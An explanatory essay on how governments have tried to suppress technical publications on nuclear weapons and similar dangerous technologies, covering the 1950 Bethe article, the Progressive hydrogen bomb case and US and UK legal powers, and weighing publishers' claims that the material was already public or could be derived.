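# Government suppression of technical publications on dangerous technologies, and the defence that the material can be partly reconstructed

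## What is being suppressed, and what does the defence claim?

Governments sometimes try to stop people from publishing technical information because they expect it to help someone do great harm. Officials have objected on this ground to weapon designs, encryption methods, research on pathogens, files for making guns and, recently, access to AI models. The people who want to publish usually respond with the reconstructability defence, which claims that a government should not restrict a publication, or that the publication does little harm, because others already have its content or could piece it together.

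An information hazard is a risk of harm that comes from the spread of true information. Uplift is how much a publication increases someone's chance or speed of causing harm, compared with what they could have done without it. A weapon design may give a great deal of uplift to some readers, but it gives none to a reader who already has the design. How dangerous a text is therefore depends on who reads it and what they already had.

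### The hydrogen bomb article of 1950

In January 1950 President Truman decided that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb, which nobody yet knew how to build. Scientific American planned four articles on the decision. Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist who had led theoretical physics at the wartime bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, wrote the second. He explained the physics of fusion and then argued, on political and moral grounds, that the country should reconsider the decision.

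The most detailed account from the time is the Federation of American Scientists' *F. A. S. Newsletter* (1950), a partisan source, since the Federation spoke for scientists who opposed the government's policy. On 14 March the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, telegraphed its laboratories and contractors to tell their scientists not to discuss any thermonuclear subject, classified or not. The next day it asked Scientific American to withhold Bethe's article. Bethe had sent his draft to about sixty colleagues well in advance, including an AEC commissioner who was away, and printing had begun by the time the AEC contacted the editors. The editors cut several statements about the bomb's fuel and about how long the project might take. Under AEC supervision, 3,000 finished copies were burned, and the plates and proofs were also destroyed.

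Some later retellings have embellished the story. MuckRock's *Read the Scientific American article the government deemed too dangerous to publish* describes federal agents raiding the offices and destroying every printed issue. The historian Alfred McCoy, writing in Scientific American in 2020, gives a less dramatic version, in which a colleague of publisher Gerard Piel proposed the burning himself. The colleague told the security officers that shredding would not be enough because someone could put the pieces back together.

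Piel said that some of the deleted lines were already public, according to Physics Today's *H‐Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950). The Federation of American Scientists reported his magazine's further claims that newspapers had widely quoted some of the statements and that a former AEC commissioner, Robert Bacher, later made others with the agency's approval. A radio broadcast is better evidence than the magazine's word. On 26 February, more than two weeks before the AEC stepped in, Bethe and three other scientists discussed the bomb on national radio, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950) printed the transcript. One of the four named the fuel and supposed that everyone knew it by then. Bethe said that the work would probably take several years. The cut sentences may have been more exact than the broadcast, but the fuel and the likely timescale had both been discussed publicly.

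The AEC's argument could hold even if this was true. At a press conference on 29 March, it argued that even an unclassified remark might tell a listener what the project was doing if the speaker was connected with it. When a reporter asked whether the agency had power over unclassified information, its acting chairman supposed that it did not.

That admission was legally damaging, but the AEC's argument about uplift is better than it sounds. A foreign weapons designer with ten published guesses does not know which is right, and an insider's word can rule out the other nine. Bethe had reasoned in a similar way. He said in the broadcast that he had opposed public talk of the bomb before Truman's decision, because it showed the Russians that Americans considered the bomb feasible. A sentence that has already been published word for word can still give uplift when an insider repeats it. The argument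 is much weaker against an author with no inside knowledge.

### From a court order to a polite request

Prior restraint is a government order or licence requirement that stops publication before it happens. American courts are far more hostile to it than to prosecution after publication, because readers never see the suppressed text and cannot judge whether the censor was right. Officials still have a reason to prefer prior restraint for information hazards, since punishing the author cannot retrieve a weapon design that people have already copied.

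The 1950 episode fits neither description neatly. Time magazine reported that the AEC "ordered" the deletion of four technical paragraphs, whereas the Federation described a request to withhold the article. In McCoy's account, the AEC sent a telegram barring publication, would not say what it objected to because any detail could compromise security, and finally accepted what Piel's side regarded as "ritual deletions". No judge took part, so Piel had nothing to appeal against, but the result was the same as a prior restraint would have produced.

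Governments have several such routes. Roughly from the hardest to the softest:

- A court order against a named publication, such as the one a federal judge issued in 1979 against a hydrogen bomb article in The Progressive, a political monthly.
- A statute that makes a whole subject secret, or that requires a licence before anyone may publish or export it.
- An instruction to people whom the government employs, funds or has cleared for secret work. The AEC's telegram of 14 March was of this kind, and it reached unclassified matter that the agency could hardly have forbidden to strangers.
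- A warning to the publisher. In 1946 the War Department offered nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania a choice: drop one section of their book on nuclear fission and receive a letter of approval, or keep it and have their publisher receive a letter of objection.
- A request, with no stated penalty. The wartime Office of Censorship ran on requests alone.

The soft methods work because people who refuse can be harmed in other ways. Piel told the New York Times about the burning partly because he feared someone at the AEC would leak the matter to Senator McCarthy first. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) relates in *A tale of openness and secrecy* that the book was held against one of the Pennsylvania authors, then a graduate student, at a security clearance hearing in 1948.

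Each of these methods also risks revealing what it is meant to hide. When the Pennsylvania manuscript reached Los Alamos for review, the laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, saw that the government could ask for a whole topic to be left out but could hardly mark the offending lines without confirming that they were correct. He advised the War Department to say that the book involved none of its work and to make no further comment. The AEC's refusal to give Piel particulars four years later may have been obstruction, but it also follows from the problem Bradbury saw. As a wartime reporter at Life, Piel had seen a telegram listing "atomic energy" and "uranium" among the topics the press should avoid, and he recalled taking it as a reading list.

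### Four claims in one defence

After the burning Piel issued a statement, which Dan Vergano quotes in an opinion article for Scientific American, that "there is a very large body of technical information in the public domain" which citizens need in order to judge policy. Public domain here means information already available to the public; it has nothing to do with expired copyright. The sentence is true and settles little, because people who argue this way run together four different claims:

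1. The content is already published whole.
2. It is published in scattered parts.
3. A competent expert could derive it.
4. Others will soon find it anyway.

Evidence for one of these claims usually doesn't support the next. The first implies that the content is available today, and the fourth implies that it is not. A publisher may offer one as a fallback in case the other fails, but both cannot be true of the same sentence in the publication.

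The easiest claim to check is that the content has already been published in full. Newspaper quotations of Bethe's deleted statements are an example. Proving the claim requires an earlier document that gives the same content in the same detail and that the readers the government fears could have found. The magazine also cited Bacher's statements, but these came after the AEC had asked for the cuts. They suggest that the agency was inconsistent, but they cannot show what was public when it acted.

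A news report from the same month, March 1950, gives an example of scattered parts. "Hush-Hush" in U.S. on H-Bomb describes how the New Republic magazine used published data to estimate the American stockpile at 200 to 300 atomic bombs. The true number was secret, and Bacher complained that May that citizens could not judge policy without it. To prove a claim of this kind, a publisher has to list the parts and where each one appeared, then show that someone without inside knowledge could find them, recognise that they belonged together and join them correctly. The last step is hard to prove because outsiders could check the New Republic's arithmetic, but only an official could say whether the answer was right, and officials were not going to. Publishing the assembled material also saves readers the labour of finding and joining the parts, which is sometimes most of the work. In many of these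 cases, the real dispute is over how much that saving helps a hostile reader, and a list of sources does not resolve it.

The Pennsylvania physicists set out to prove the third claim, that a competent expert could derive the content. All nine had worked on radar during the war, and none specialised in fission. In the autumn of 1945 they gave one another seminars based on the pre-war literature and the Smyth report, the official technical history of the bomb project, which was deliberately vague about weapon design. They extrapolated where these sources stopped and arrived at, among other things, a simplified description of a bomb assembly method that was still secret. They wrote in the introduction to their manuscript that any physicist, of any nationality, could have worked out everything in it from the same reading.

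This is close to the best evidence the third claim can have, because people without access did the derivation and could name their sources. Officials still suspected that secret information had reached the group. William Hutchinson, the head of the project's Declassification Office, accused the group of having seen secret reports. William Stephens, who had led the seminars, answered that one suspicious figure came from a remark by Niels Bohr in the New York Times and one suspicious word from the college dictionary. William Parsons, a naval officer who had worked on the bomb, thought that bright young physicists could talk to former Los Alamos staff and learn from their reactions which guesses were close. Wellerstein reports these suspicions without any proof of them, but they show that a derivation has to rule out both secret reports and hints from insiders before it counts as evidence.

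An expert's opinion, given after reading the answer, is weaker evidence. According to *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), four physicists who reviewed a draft of the 1979 Progressive article found ideas in it that had not occurred to them. They judged that any competent physicist who worked on the problem would probably deduce these ideas, though none of the four had ever tried. They may well have been right, but most solutions look deducible once one has seen them. Competence also varies, so what nine university physicists can do in a term is good evidence of what a foreign weapons laboratory could do, but shows rather little about a small group of terrorists.

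The claim that others will soon find it anyway is a forecast. The scientists who founded the Federation made it about the atomic bomb in 1945. They said there was "no secret to be kept", because Soviet physicists could discover the same facts of nature, and secrecy would at most slow them slightly. Supporting such a claim requires dated independent discoveries, or signs that a rival is working on the problem and is close. It also requires a number in place of "soon". Lead time, meaning how long a restriction delays others from getting the same knowledge, might be a month or a decade, and the difference may matter a great deal to a government. Manley (1950), in an article on declassification, quotes a committee that did not believe concealing scientific information could serve American security in any long term, but a government could agree with that and still want a delay of three years.

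The hydrogen bomb supplies evidence on both sides. DeVolpi and colleagues point out that Soviet scientists recognised for themselves that such a weapon might be feasible, which was a short step for anyone who knew what powers the stars. Working out how to build one was harder. Bethe, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, said that in January 1950 there was no clear technical programme to follow, and that more people could not have produced more progress during the following year. Then Edward Teller had an idea that Bethe called a stroke of genius, of a kind one cannot plan for. In a memorandum to senior officials, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Bethe also denied that the Russians could have reached a usable weapon simply by developing what the spy Klaus Fuchs had given them in 1946. Bethe was defending the pace of the American programme on both occasions,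 so he had some interest in making the discovery sound hard. But if he was even partly right, the claim that "others will find it" is much more likely to hold for results that follow from common knowledge than for results that depend on somebody's inspiration.

### Why "partly" matters

Few disputed texts are wholly public or wholly new. The usual defence amounts to a claim that the material can be partly reconstructed, which means the reader could not have assembled the rest. Uplift comes from that remainder, which may be a single fact, confirmation that a guess was right, or months of sorting that the reader no longer has to do. The share of the text that is public is almost no guide to how much uplift it gives. A manuscript might contain ninety-nine pages of textbook physics and one page that provides the uplift, and its author could truthfully say that nearly all of it was already in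 the library.

Most of the Pennsylvania book reviewed published work, and the War Department was prepared to let most of it through. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the bomb project, insisted only on removing the section on bomb design. Hutchinson recorded that the department preferred potential enemies to work out the secret method for themselves rather than read it in American literature. The department was therefore arguing about uplift, while conceding that an enemy could derive the method. The authors gave way. The book finally appeared in late 1948, with the chapter ending before bomb design, and one journal described it as a review of known facts.

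A text can also have gaps of its own, which are easy to confuse with the remainder. The four reviewers of the 1979 draft could not tell what was missing from it. They saw none of the quantities a builder would need, and thought that only a large, technically advanced nation could get from the draft to a weapon, at a cost of billions. Such gaps reduce uplift for readers who cannot fill them. That is a reason to think a publication is harmless to most people even when part of it is new, but it is not evidence that the new part was already available.

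Focusing on the remainder also limits what a censor can justify suppressing. If four paragraphs are the problem, suppressing the rest of the article needs a separate justification. Bradbury's problem is a reason against cutting so narrowly, since the more precisely officials cut, the more they confirm. Groves cut one section in 1946, and the benefit of even that cut is doubtful. The government did not declassify the method until 1951, well after the Soviet Union had shown that it had mastered it. The cut kept the method from the Soviet Union, the rival that most concerned officials, for about three years at most, and possibly not at all.

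## Which legal powers let a government stop a technical publication?

The officials who dealt with Bethe and the Pennsylvania physicists got most of what they wanted through requests or threats. Governments also have formal powers, which differ in whom they bind, what officials must show before using them, and whether an author can avoid them by proving that the information was already available.

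### Court orders and the First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech or of the press, so it limits every power American officials have over publication. The Supreme Court decided how it applies to prior restraint in two cases that did not involve technology.

In 1927 Minnesota officials used a public nuisance law to shut down The Saturday Press, a Minneapolis newspaper in which Jay Near accused the police chief of serving gangsters. The US Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four in Near v. Minnesota (1931). Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes accepted that there were exceptions to press freedom, and wrote that nobody would question that a government might prevent publication of "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops".

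An enemy can act on a sailing date at once with ships it already has, but the date is worthless after the transport arrives. A weapon design stays useful for decades, but a reader needs materials, money and skill to cause harm with it. Near's newspaper contained no military information, so the Court did not have to decide which other secrets are similar enough to a sailing date for a government to block their publication.

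In June 1971, the New York Times began printing extracts from the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop it and lost in the Supreme Court, six to three. The Court's short unsigned opinion held that any prior restraint faces a "heavy presumption" against it and that the government had not justified this one. The Court did not explain what would have been enough, so lawyers usually turn to Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion, joined by Justice Byron White. Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

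Only two justices signed that sentence, but it matters because the government had three votes and needed two more. Two other justices, Hugo Black and William Douglas, opposed practically any restraint on the press, so the government had to find those votes among the justices nearer the middle.

Stewart's standard is hard to apply to technical publications. The damage from publishing a weapon design would be irreparable, but it would seldom be immediate, because a reader still has to build the weapon, or certain, because most readers never will. A government lawyer could reply that the damage is the loss of the secret, which happens on the day of publication. Stewart's opinion concerned a diplomatic and military history, and it gives little help in choosing between these two readings of "damage".

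Prior availability is not a separate defence under this test, but it weakens the government's proof that the new publication would cause the damage. White similarly observed that the newspapers had already begun to publish, that many unauthorised people had the documents, and that an injunction was therefore unlikely to prevent much. This reasoning helps a publisher whose material is already fully public more than one who has assembled it from scattered parts.

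A court order also binds only the publisher it names and people acting with that publisher. While a temporary order barred the Times from continuing its series, the Washington Post began its own from the same documents, and a different judge refused to stop it. The government eventually lost its case against the Times, but it had delayed publication by about two weeks. A delay that short could protect a troopship, but it would provide very little lead time if the publication contained a bomb design.

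Another reason for White's vote was that Congress had not authorised the restraint. The government had relied on the Espionage Act, which makes it a crime to pass on certain defence information but has no provision for stopping a newspaper from publishing it. White left open how he would rule where Congress had authorised a restraint, as it had for nuclear information.

### Nuclear information and the born secret doctrine

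Congress created the category of Restricted Data in 1946 and kept it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The definition in the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982) covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category excludes information that officials have declassified or removed from it. It has no exception for information that is already public or that the government never had.

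Those two omissions are the basis of the born secret doctrine, under which Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private person using public sources. It stays secret until an official decides otherwise, whereas other information becomes classified only when an official decides it should be. The U.S. Code requires the AEC, whose role the Department of Energy has inherited, to keep reviewing what it can safely release. For data mainly about the military use of atomic weapons, the Defense Department must also agree that publication poses no "unreasonable risk", and the President settles disagreements.

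Officials have not always taken the doctrine literally. Notices from 1967 and 1972 let researchers work openly on most new methods of isotope separation, a step in producing bomb material. Information about such a method becomes secret only when the method shows a reasonable potential to produce practical quantities, not when the information is created.

Under section 224 of the Act, communicating Restricted Data is a crime only if the person intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, or has "reason to believe" that someone will use the data in that way. The "reason to believe" offence carries up to ten years in prison. It depends on what the person had grounds to expect, so an editor with peaceful motives could still commit it. It makes no difference whether the person obtained the data lawfully.

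Under Section 232, when the agency judges that someone is about to break the Act, the Attorney General can ask a federal court for an injunction to stop them. As the statute is worded, the government would have to show that the text contains Restricted Data, that the person is about to communicate it, and that they have the required intent or reason to believe. This is much less than Stewart asked for, because the statute doesn't require the damage to be immediate or certain. The First Amendment still applies, but no appeal court has decided how far it raises the statutory standard. The government used both sections against The Progressive in 1979 and dropped the case before an appeal court could rule.

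The definition has no exception for public information, so prior availability can help an author only through the "reason to believe" requirement. An author who repeats an encyclopaedia entry can argue that it gives no foreign government an advantage. The argument is weaker for someone who spends months assembling a design from scattered sources, especially if they advertise how hard the work was.

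### Secrecy orders on patents

An inventor who wants a patent has to describe the invention to the government, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials keep the description secret. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* sets out the procedure. If the government has no property interest in an invention but the patent commissioner thinks publishing it might harm national security, the commissioner shows the application to the defence agencies. If an agency head believes that publication "would be detrimental to the national security", the commissioner must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order does not require a judge's approval or proof that the agency head is right.

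An order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed as often as it likes. Until 1979 the agency did not need renewals, because an order made during a national emergency continues until six months after the emergency ends, and President Truman's declaration of 1950 stayed in force for nearly three decades. One application filed in 1936 for a device to encode messages became a patent only in 2000, long after the technology was obsolete.

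An order binds the applicant and anyone else who knows of it. It covers the invention in any form, so the inventor cannot publish it in a journal article instead. Breaking an order can bring two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, besides the loss of the patent application. Someone who independently invents the same thing and does not know of the order is free to publish.

Unusually, the patent rules expressly allow the defence of prior availability. USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* explains that an inventor may petition the US Patent and Trademark Office to lift an order on the ground that it is "ineffectual or futile". An inventor who relies on earlier publications must give complete details of them and should attach copies. According to USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the office forwards each petition to the appropriate defence agency, which weighs the evidence and will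 often be the agency that wanted the order. An inventor who loses there can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

The argument can also hurt the inventor who makes it. To be patented, an invention must be new and must not have been obvious to a skilled person in the field. An earlier document that discloses the whole invention may get the secrecy order lifted but also rule out a patent. An inventor who says that any competent expert could have derived the idea comes close to admitting that it was obvious. Arguing that only parts were public puts the patent at less risk, but it gives the agency less reason to lift the order.

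One rule on earlier disclosures suggests that officials still worry about confirming secrets, as Bradbury did in 1946. An inventor who has already shown the invention to an American in the United States must tell that person about the secrecy order and the penalties. An inventor who has shown it to a foreign national, or to anyone abroad, must not mention the order and must instead report the person's name to the USPTO. A foreigner who learned of the order would know that American officials took the idea seriously, although the USPTO says that an order does not indicate an invention's value.

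The latest official count, from patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, shows 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. There were 356 new orders that year, up from 125 in 2023 and 45 in 2020, and 40 orders were rescinded. The Navy sponsored 168 of the new orders. None of the new orders applied to private inventors, meaning those who made their inventions without government support, compared with 25 in 2023. In *Your patent sucks*, patent attorney Hansen (2026) gives a later total of 6,543 and reports 18 orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025, but he names no source for either figure.

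Most secrecy orders therefore fall on people who already work with the government and may have agreed to secrecy anyway. The few on private inventors are harder to reconcile with the First Amendment. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought these orders might be especially open to challenge as prior restraints, but knew of no such challenge in court. The next year, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple who had devised a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, sued the Air Force and the Defense Department, partly on First Amendment grounds. The government lifted its orders and paid them $63,000, so no judge ruled on the constitutional question.

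Publicity can get a secrecy order lifted as effectively as a lawsuit. In 1978 the National Security Agency had an order placed on a device that disguised telephone conversations. The inventors complained to the press, and the agency had the order rescinded within months. The government loses little by backing down over one invention, but a court defeat could threaten every order on a private inventor.

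### Export rules

Export law can treat sharing information as an export, so an American who emails controlled technical data abroad, or explains it to a foreign colleague in the same laboratory, may need a licence first. The Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and related technical data.

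Under both sets of rules, officials publish lists of what they control. To enforce the rules, they must show that the information falls within a controlled category and that the exporter lacked a required licence. A criminal conviction also requires proof that the exporter acted wilfully. Officials do not have to predict what any particular reader would do with the information. Congress has also barred courts from reviewing the State Department's decision to put an item on its munitions list.

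Foreigners can read any open scientific paper, so much ordinary research would need a licence without the exclusion for published material. The two American versions of this exclusion differ. Under the EAR, unclassified technology is outside the rules once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution, for instance in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. Submitting a manuscript to a journal with the aim of publishing it also qualifies. An author's own publication therefore takes such technology outside the rules, even if nobody has published it before. The Commerce Department has made exceptions to the exclusion for some encryption software and for certain files used to make guns, and both subjects have led to litigation.

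The ITAR exclusion covers information that is already available to the public through bookshops, libraries, open conferences and similar channels. The State Department has argued that a person who holds controlled data needs approval from the department or another agency before publishing it. In 2015 the department proposed to state this requirement in the rules, but it left the wording out of the definitions it issued in 2016. If the department is right, prior availability is a complete defence under ITAR, but authors cannot create that defence by publishing the data themselves without approval.

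Both sets of rules also exclude fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. ITAR limits the exclusion to work at accredited American universities and colleges. Researchers lose the exclusion if they accept a sponsor's restrictions on what they publish, so an agency can often use a contract to gain control it would otherwise lack.

Under the European Union's dual-use regulation, adopted in 2021, national authorities in the member states decide on licences. The regulation has exclusions similar to the American ones. Its controls on technology transfers do not apply to information in the public domain, to basic scientific research, or to the minimum information that a patent application needs. The regulation counts information as in the public domain when someone "has" made it available without restrictions on further distribution, so an author who has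 not yet published may have to rely on the research exclusion. That exclusion is narrower than its American equivalent. It covers work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily directed at a practical aim, whereas the American definition can include applied research.

None of these exclusions depends on how much a publication would add to someone's ability to cause harm. Someone who combines public sources into a dangerous document can usually take it outside the EAR by posting it online. Under ITAR, one unpublished paragraph of controlled data can require a licence even if the rest of the text is public.

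### Directive 189 and federally funded research

President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 in September 1985, amid worry that the Soviet Union was learning too much from open American science. It covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. The results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and where national security requires control, the agency is to classify the work. Agencies may restrict unclassified fundamental research only where a statute provides for it, so the Atomic Energy Act and the export laws still apply.

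The directive binds agencies, not scientists. To stop a publication, an agency must meet the ordinary requirements for classification. Under the executive order that President Obama signed in 2009, the information must belong to the government, come from work done by or for it, or be under its control, and an official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause. The order also forbids officials to classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security. These conditions make it hard for an agency to suppress a paper it becomes worried about after funding the work, but they don't hinder an agency that funds the work as classified from the start.

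Prior availability is a weak argument once an agency has classified something. Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify the information, so a scientist with a security clearance may not repeat it just because newspapers have printed it. National Security Decision Directive 189, which favours keeping fundamental research unrestricted, is only presidential policy. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001 that it remained in force, but a later president could withdraw it without Congress.

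### Defence notices in the United Kingdom

Britain has had a system of requests to editors since 1912. A committee of officials and senior media figures, now called the Defence and Security Media Advisory Committee, issues notices that ask editors to seek advice from its secretary before publishing certain kinds of information. One of the five standing notices covers nuclear and other weapon systems. Editors are free to ignore the advice.

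The notices are not legally binding, and the government does not have to prove anything to a court. The secretary considers how widely the information is already available when deciding what to advise, and an editor who disagrees can publish. Editors still have reasons to comply. The Official Secrets Acts apply whether or not an editor follows the advice, and the government can still ask a court for an injunction. The system also depends on editors expecting to deal with the committee again. A foreign website, or a physicist posting a manuscript, has much less reason to consult the secretary first.

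### The powers compared

| Power | Whom it binds | What the government must show | Is prior availability a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US court order under the Pentagon Papers test | The named publisher and people acting with it | In Stewart's formula, that disclosure will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage | Not a separate defence, but it undermines proof that the new publication would cause the damage |
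| Atomic Energy Act | Anyone who communicates Restricted Data | That the text contains Restricted Data, and that the person intends or has reason to believe it will injure the US or help a foreign nation; the First Amendment may require more | Not in the definition; it can help to rebut "reason to believe" |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Patent applicants, and others who know of the order | An agency head's opinion that publication would harm national security | Yes, as a ground for a petition, which a defence agency decides |
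| EAR | Anyone exporting controlled technology, including to a foreigner inside the US | That the technology needed a licence and the exporter had none | Yes; an author's own open publication usually also qualifies |
| ITAR | Anyone exporting technical data on weapons, including to a foreigner inside the US | That the data needed a licence and the exporter had none | Yes for data already public; the State Department disputes that authors may put it there without approval |
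| EU dual-use regulation | Exporters of listed technology from the EU | That the technology needed a licence and the exporter had none | Yes, if someone has made it available without restrictions on further distribution |
| Directive 189 | US agencies that fund fundamental research | That the work meets the requirements for classification, unless a statute allows another restriction | Weak; a leak does not declassify information |
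| UK defence notices | Nobody; editors comply voluntarily | Nothing | The secretary considers it, and the editor decides |

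## Why did a US judge block The Progressive's hydrogen bomb article, and why did the case collapse?

In March 1979 a federal judge used the Atomic Energy Act to stop The Progressive from printing an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. The restraint lasted about six months, which DeVolpi and colleagues, who took part in the case, call the longest in American history. The magazine argued that the material was already public or easy to derive, but the judge rejected that argument in March and again in June. In September a newspaper printed an amateur's version of the secret, and the government dropped the case.

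### How Morland assembled the article

Morland was a former Air Force pilot who had an economics degree and had taken a few undergraduate science courses. He wanted the United States to give up its nuclear weapons, and in 1978 he was looking for a model bomb to open up at his lectures. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, The Progressive's managing editor, Samuel Day, told a Department of Energy official that he wanted to tour the country's nuclear weapons plants, and the official agreed. Day passed the offer to Morland, who saw six of the seven component factories on a travel allowance of $500. The tours were unclassified, and he had no security clearance.

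Morland (2005) later described his research. His first clue came from a student at a physics seminar in Alabama, who had grown up near one of the factories and repeated something about the work there. He found conflicting drawings in two encyclopaedias. He interviewed five prominent experts, but said that none both knew the secret and was helpful. One of them, the physicist Philip Morrison, recalled a former weapons laboratory director telling him that he could work it out by thinking about it for a year. Another, George Rathjens of MIT, had for years challenged his political science graduate students to find the secret, but none had succeeded.

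Morland made his breakthrough at Los Alamos in November 1978, while interviewing a veteran of the wartime bomb project. He showed the veteran one of the encyclopaedia drawings and asked him to add some detail. The veteran said the drawing lacked a part, and Morland suddenly saw how the information he had collected fitted together. When Morland showed him a second drawing, the veteran volunteered that designers no longer used one of its components.

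Morland described doing what William Parsons had only suspected the Pennsylvania physicists of doing. Nobody had shown him a secret document, so he could fairly say that his sources were unclassified. It is harder to claim that the secret was available in a library, because two of his most useful clues came from people with some connection to the weapons plants or laboratories. The Christian Science Monitor's review of his book about the affair quoted his description of himself as "an amateur atom spy".

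### From a request for checking to a restraining order

The article included diagrams and, according to Time's *Explosion over data in "The H-Bomb Secret"*, was about 5,000 words long. In February 1979 Day sent drafts to outside reviewers, including the four physicists who later wrote *Born Secret*. They recommended extensive revision and thought Morland could attack government secrecy with far less technical detail. Most of them expected no harm from publication. One, George Stanford, telephoned Day to warn that it might reduce the bomb's mystique and prompt research that nobody would otherwise have begun. Day disagreed, because reducing that mystique was one of his main reasons for publishing.

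Another reviewer, a graduate student, passed his copy to Rathjens, who urged the editors not to print it. When they refused, Rathjens sent it to the Department of Energy. The editors then submitted the article themselves. Judge Robert Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, found that the department received it on 27 February, with a letter from Day asking officials to verify the article's technical accuracy.

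Officials could not safely grant that request, because correcting the article would have made it more accurate and approving it would have told readers that it was right. Objecting would also reveal information, as Norris Bradbury had pointed out in 1946, but the department objected anyway. On 1 March its general counsel told the editors that the article contained Restricted Data and asked them not to publish it. The next day Duane Sewell, the assistant secretary responsible for defence programmes, offered to help them rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could be published.

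The magazine refused, and on 7 March its lawyer said it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order. Morland said the editors had promised him they would fight any censorship up to the Supreme Court, and defy the Court if they lost. Morland wanted a test case to challenge the Atomic Energy Act, and the editors thought this would be a great one.

The government sued on 8 March. The judge in Madison, where the magazine had its offices, disqualified himself, and Judge Warren of Milwaukee took over the case. On 9 March Warren issued a temporary restraining order, which barred publication until the court could hold a fuller hearing. He said he would think long and hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda.

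Other journalists gave the magazine little support. The Washington Post told it to forget about publishing the article, and many editors feared that a defeat over something as frightening as a hydrogen bomb would weaken press freedom in every later case.

### The affidavits

Warren heard no witnesses in person. Both sides submitted sworn written statements (affidavits), and the most important ones were secret. Morland and the editors refused the security clearances needed to read them, because accepting would have bound them to silence. Their lawyers had clearances but could not tell them what the secret papers contained. Warren considered appointing a panel of experts to advise him, but decided it would only produce more opinions.

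Secretary of State Cyrus Vance swore for the government that publication would spread thermonuclear weapons and "irreparably impair the national security of the United States". Defense Secretary Harold Brown expected it to substantially increase the risk of such weapons spreading. The magazine printed extracts from both sides' affidavits in *The United States vs. The Progressive* (1979), including one government witness's admission that he was not a scientist and could not personally assess the disclosures. The politicians' opinions therefore added little to those of their technical advisers.

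The technical witnesses were more impressive. Roger Batzel, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, said that he personally reviewed all public material on thermonuclear weapons and did not believe it included the article's Restricted Data. Jack Rosengren, a nuclear physicist, swore that Morland had described basic concepts and some specific features of American weapons.

Hans Bethe, whose own article the AEC had cut in 1950, also testified for the government. He found technical errors in the manuscript but said that it correctly described the essential design and operation of the weapons. He did not believe that this design had appeared in the public literature or that scientists outside government weapons programmes knew it.

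The defence had used Bethe's 1950 article as evidence against that view. Theodore Postol of Argonne National Laboratory drew on it, among other sources, for an affidavit arguing that any competent physicist could derive Morland's ideas from a diagram in Edward Teller's encyclopaedia article on the hydrogen bomb. Three of his Argonne colleagues swore only that an independent panel "may very well conclude" that many competent scientists would probably reach conclusions as suggestive as Morland's. The defence's best-qualified witness, the Livermore weapon designer Ray Kidder, called parts of Rosengren's affidavit misleading. The government kept much of Kidder's testimony secret.

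Neither the weapons scientists nor the university physicists were well placed to say what an outsider could work out. The weapons scientists already knew the answer, which, as one defence witness pointed out, made it hard for them to judge what the open literature would yield. Five university physicists signed similar affidavits for the magazine, but none of them could legally read the article, so they could not swear that anything they derived from public sources matched it. The Justice Department had refused clearances to three of them before the hearing, and the other two refused on principle to accept one.

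### Warren's answers to the availability argument

On 26 March Warren granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would last until he decided the case. It covered only the Restricted Data in the manuscript, so the magazine could still print the rest. Warren gave several answers to the defendants' argument that any diligent person could find the information and that other nations already had it or could get it.

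Warren first found as fact that the article contained concepts "vital to the operation of the hydrogen bomb" that he could not find in public sources. In his June ruling, he explained that the case depended on three key concepts. The public literature had possibly revealed two of them by March, and he had granted the injunction to protect the third. One affidavit counted only eleven lines in the passages that set out the basic secret, but if Warren was right, they were enough to justify the order.

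He found Morland's article more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything in print, even in the parts that had appeared elsewhere. Public sources suggested several possible designs for a hydrogen bomb, but none correctly described the type the United States used, so someone who had read them all would still have had to choose between the designs.

Warren wrote that making that choice took enough expertise to separate relevant information from irrelevant, ask the right questions and guess well. He gave the example of G. I. Taylor, a British physicist who had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in Life magazine. Everyone who bought the magazine had the photograph, but very few could have made that calculation. Morland was a less convincing example of rare expertise because his degree was in economics, though he had been very persistent.

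Warren accepted that the article was probably not a "do-it-yourself" guide. He wrote that "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," and that a country would still need a large, sophisticated industry and a group of imaginative scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-size nation develop the bomb faster by steering it away from approaches that would fail. He noted that French physicists had left an elementary step out of an equation for the nuclear chain reaction in the late 1930s, and no other physicist noticed for about a year.

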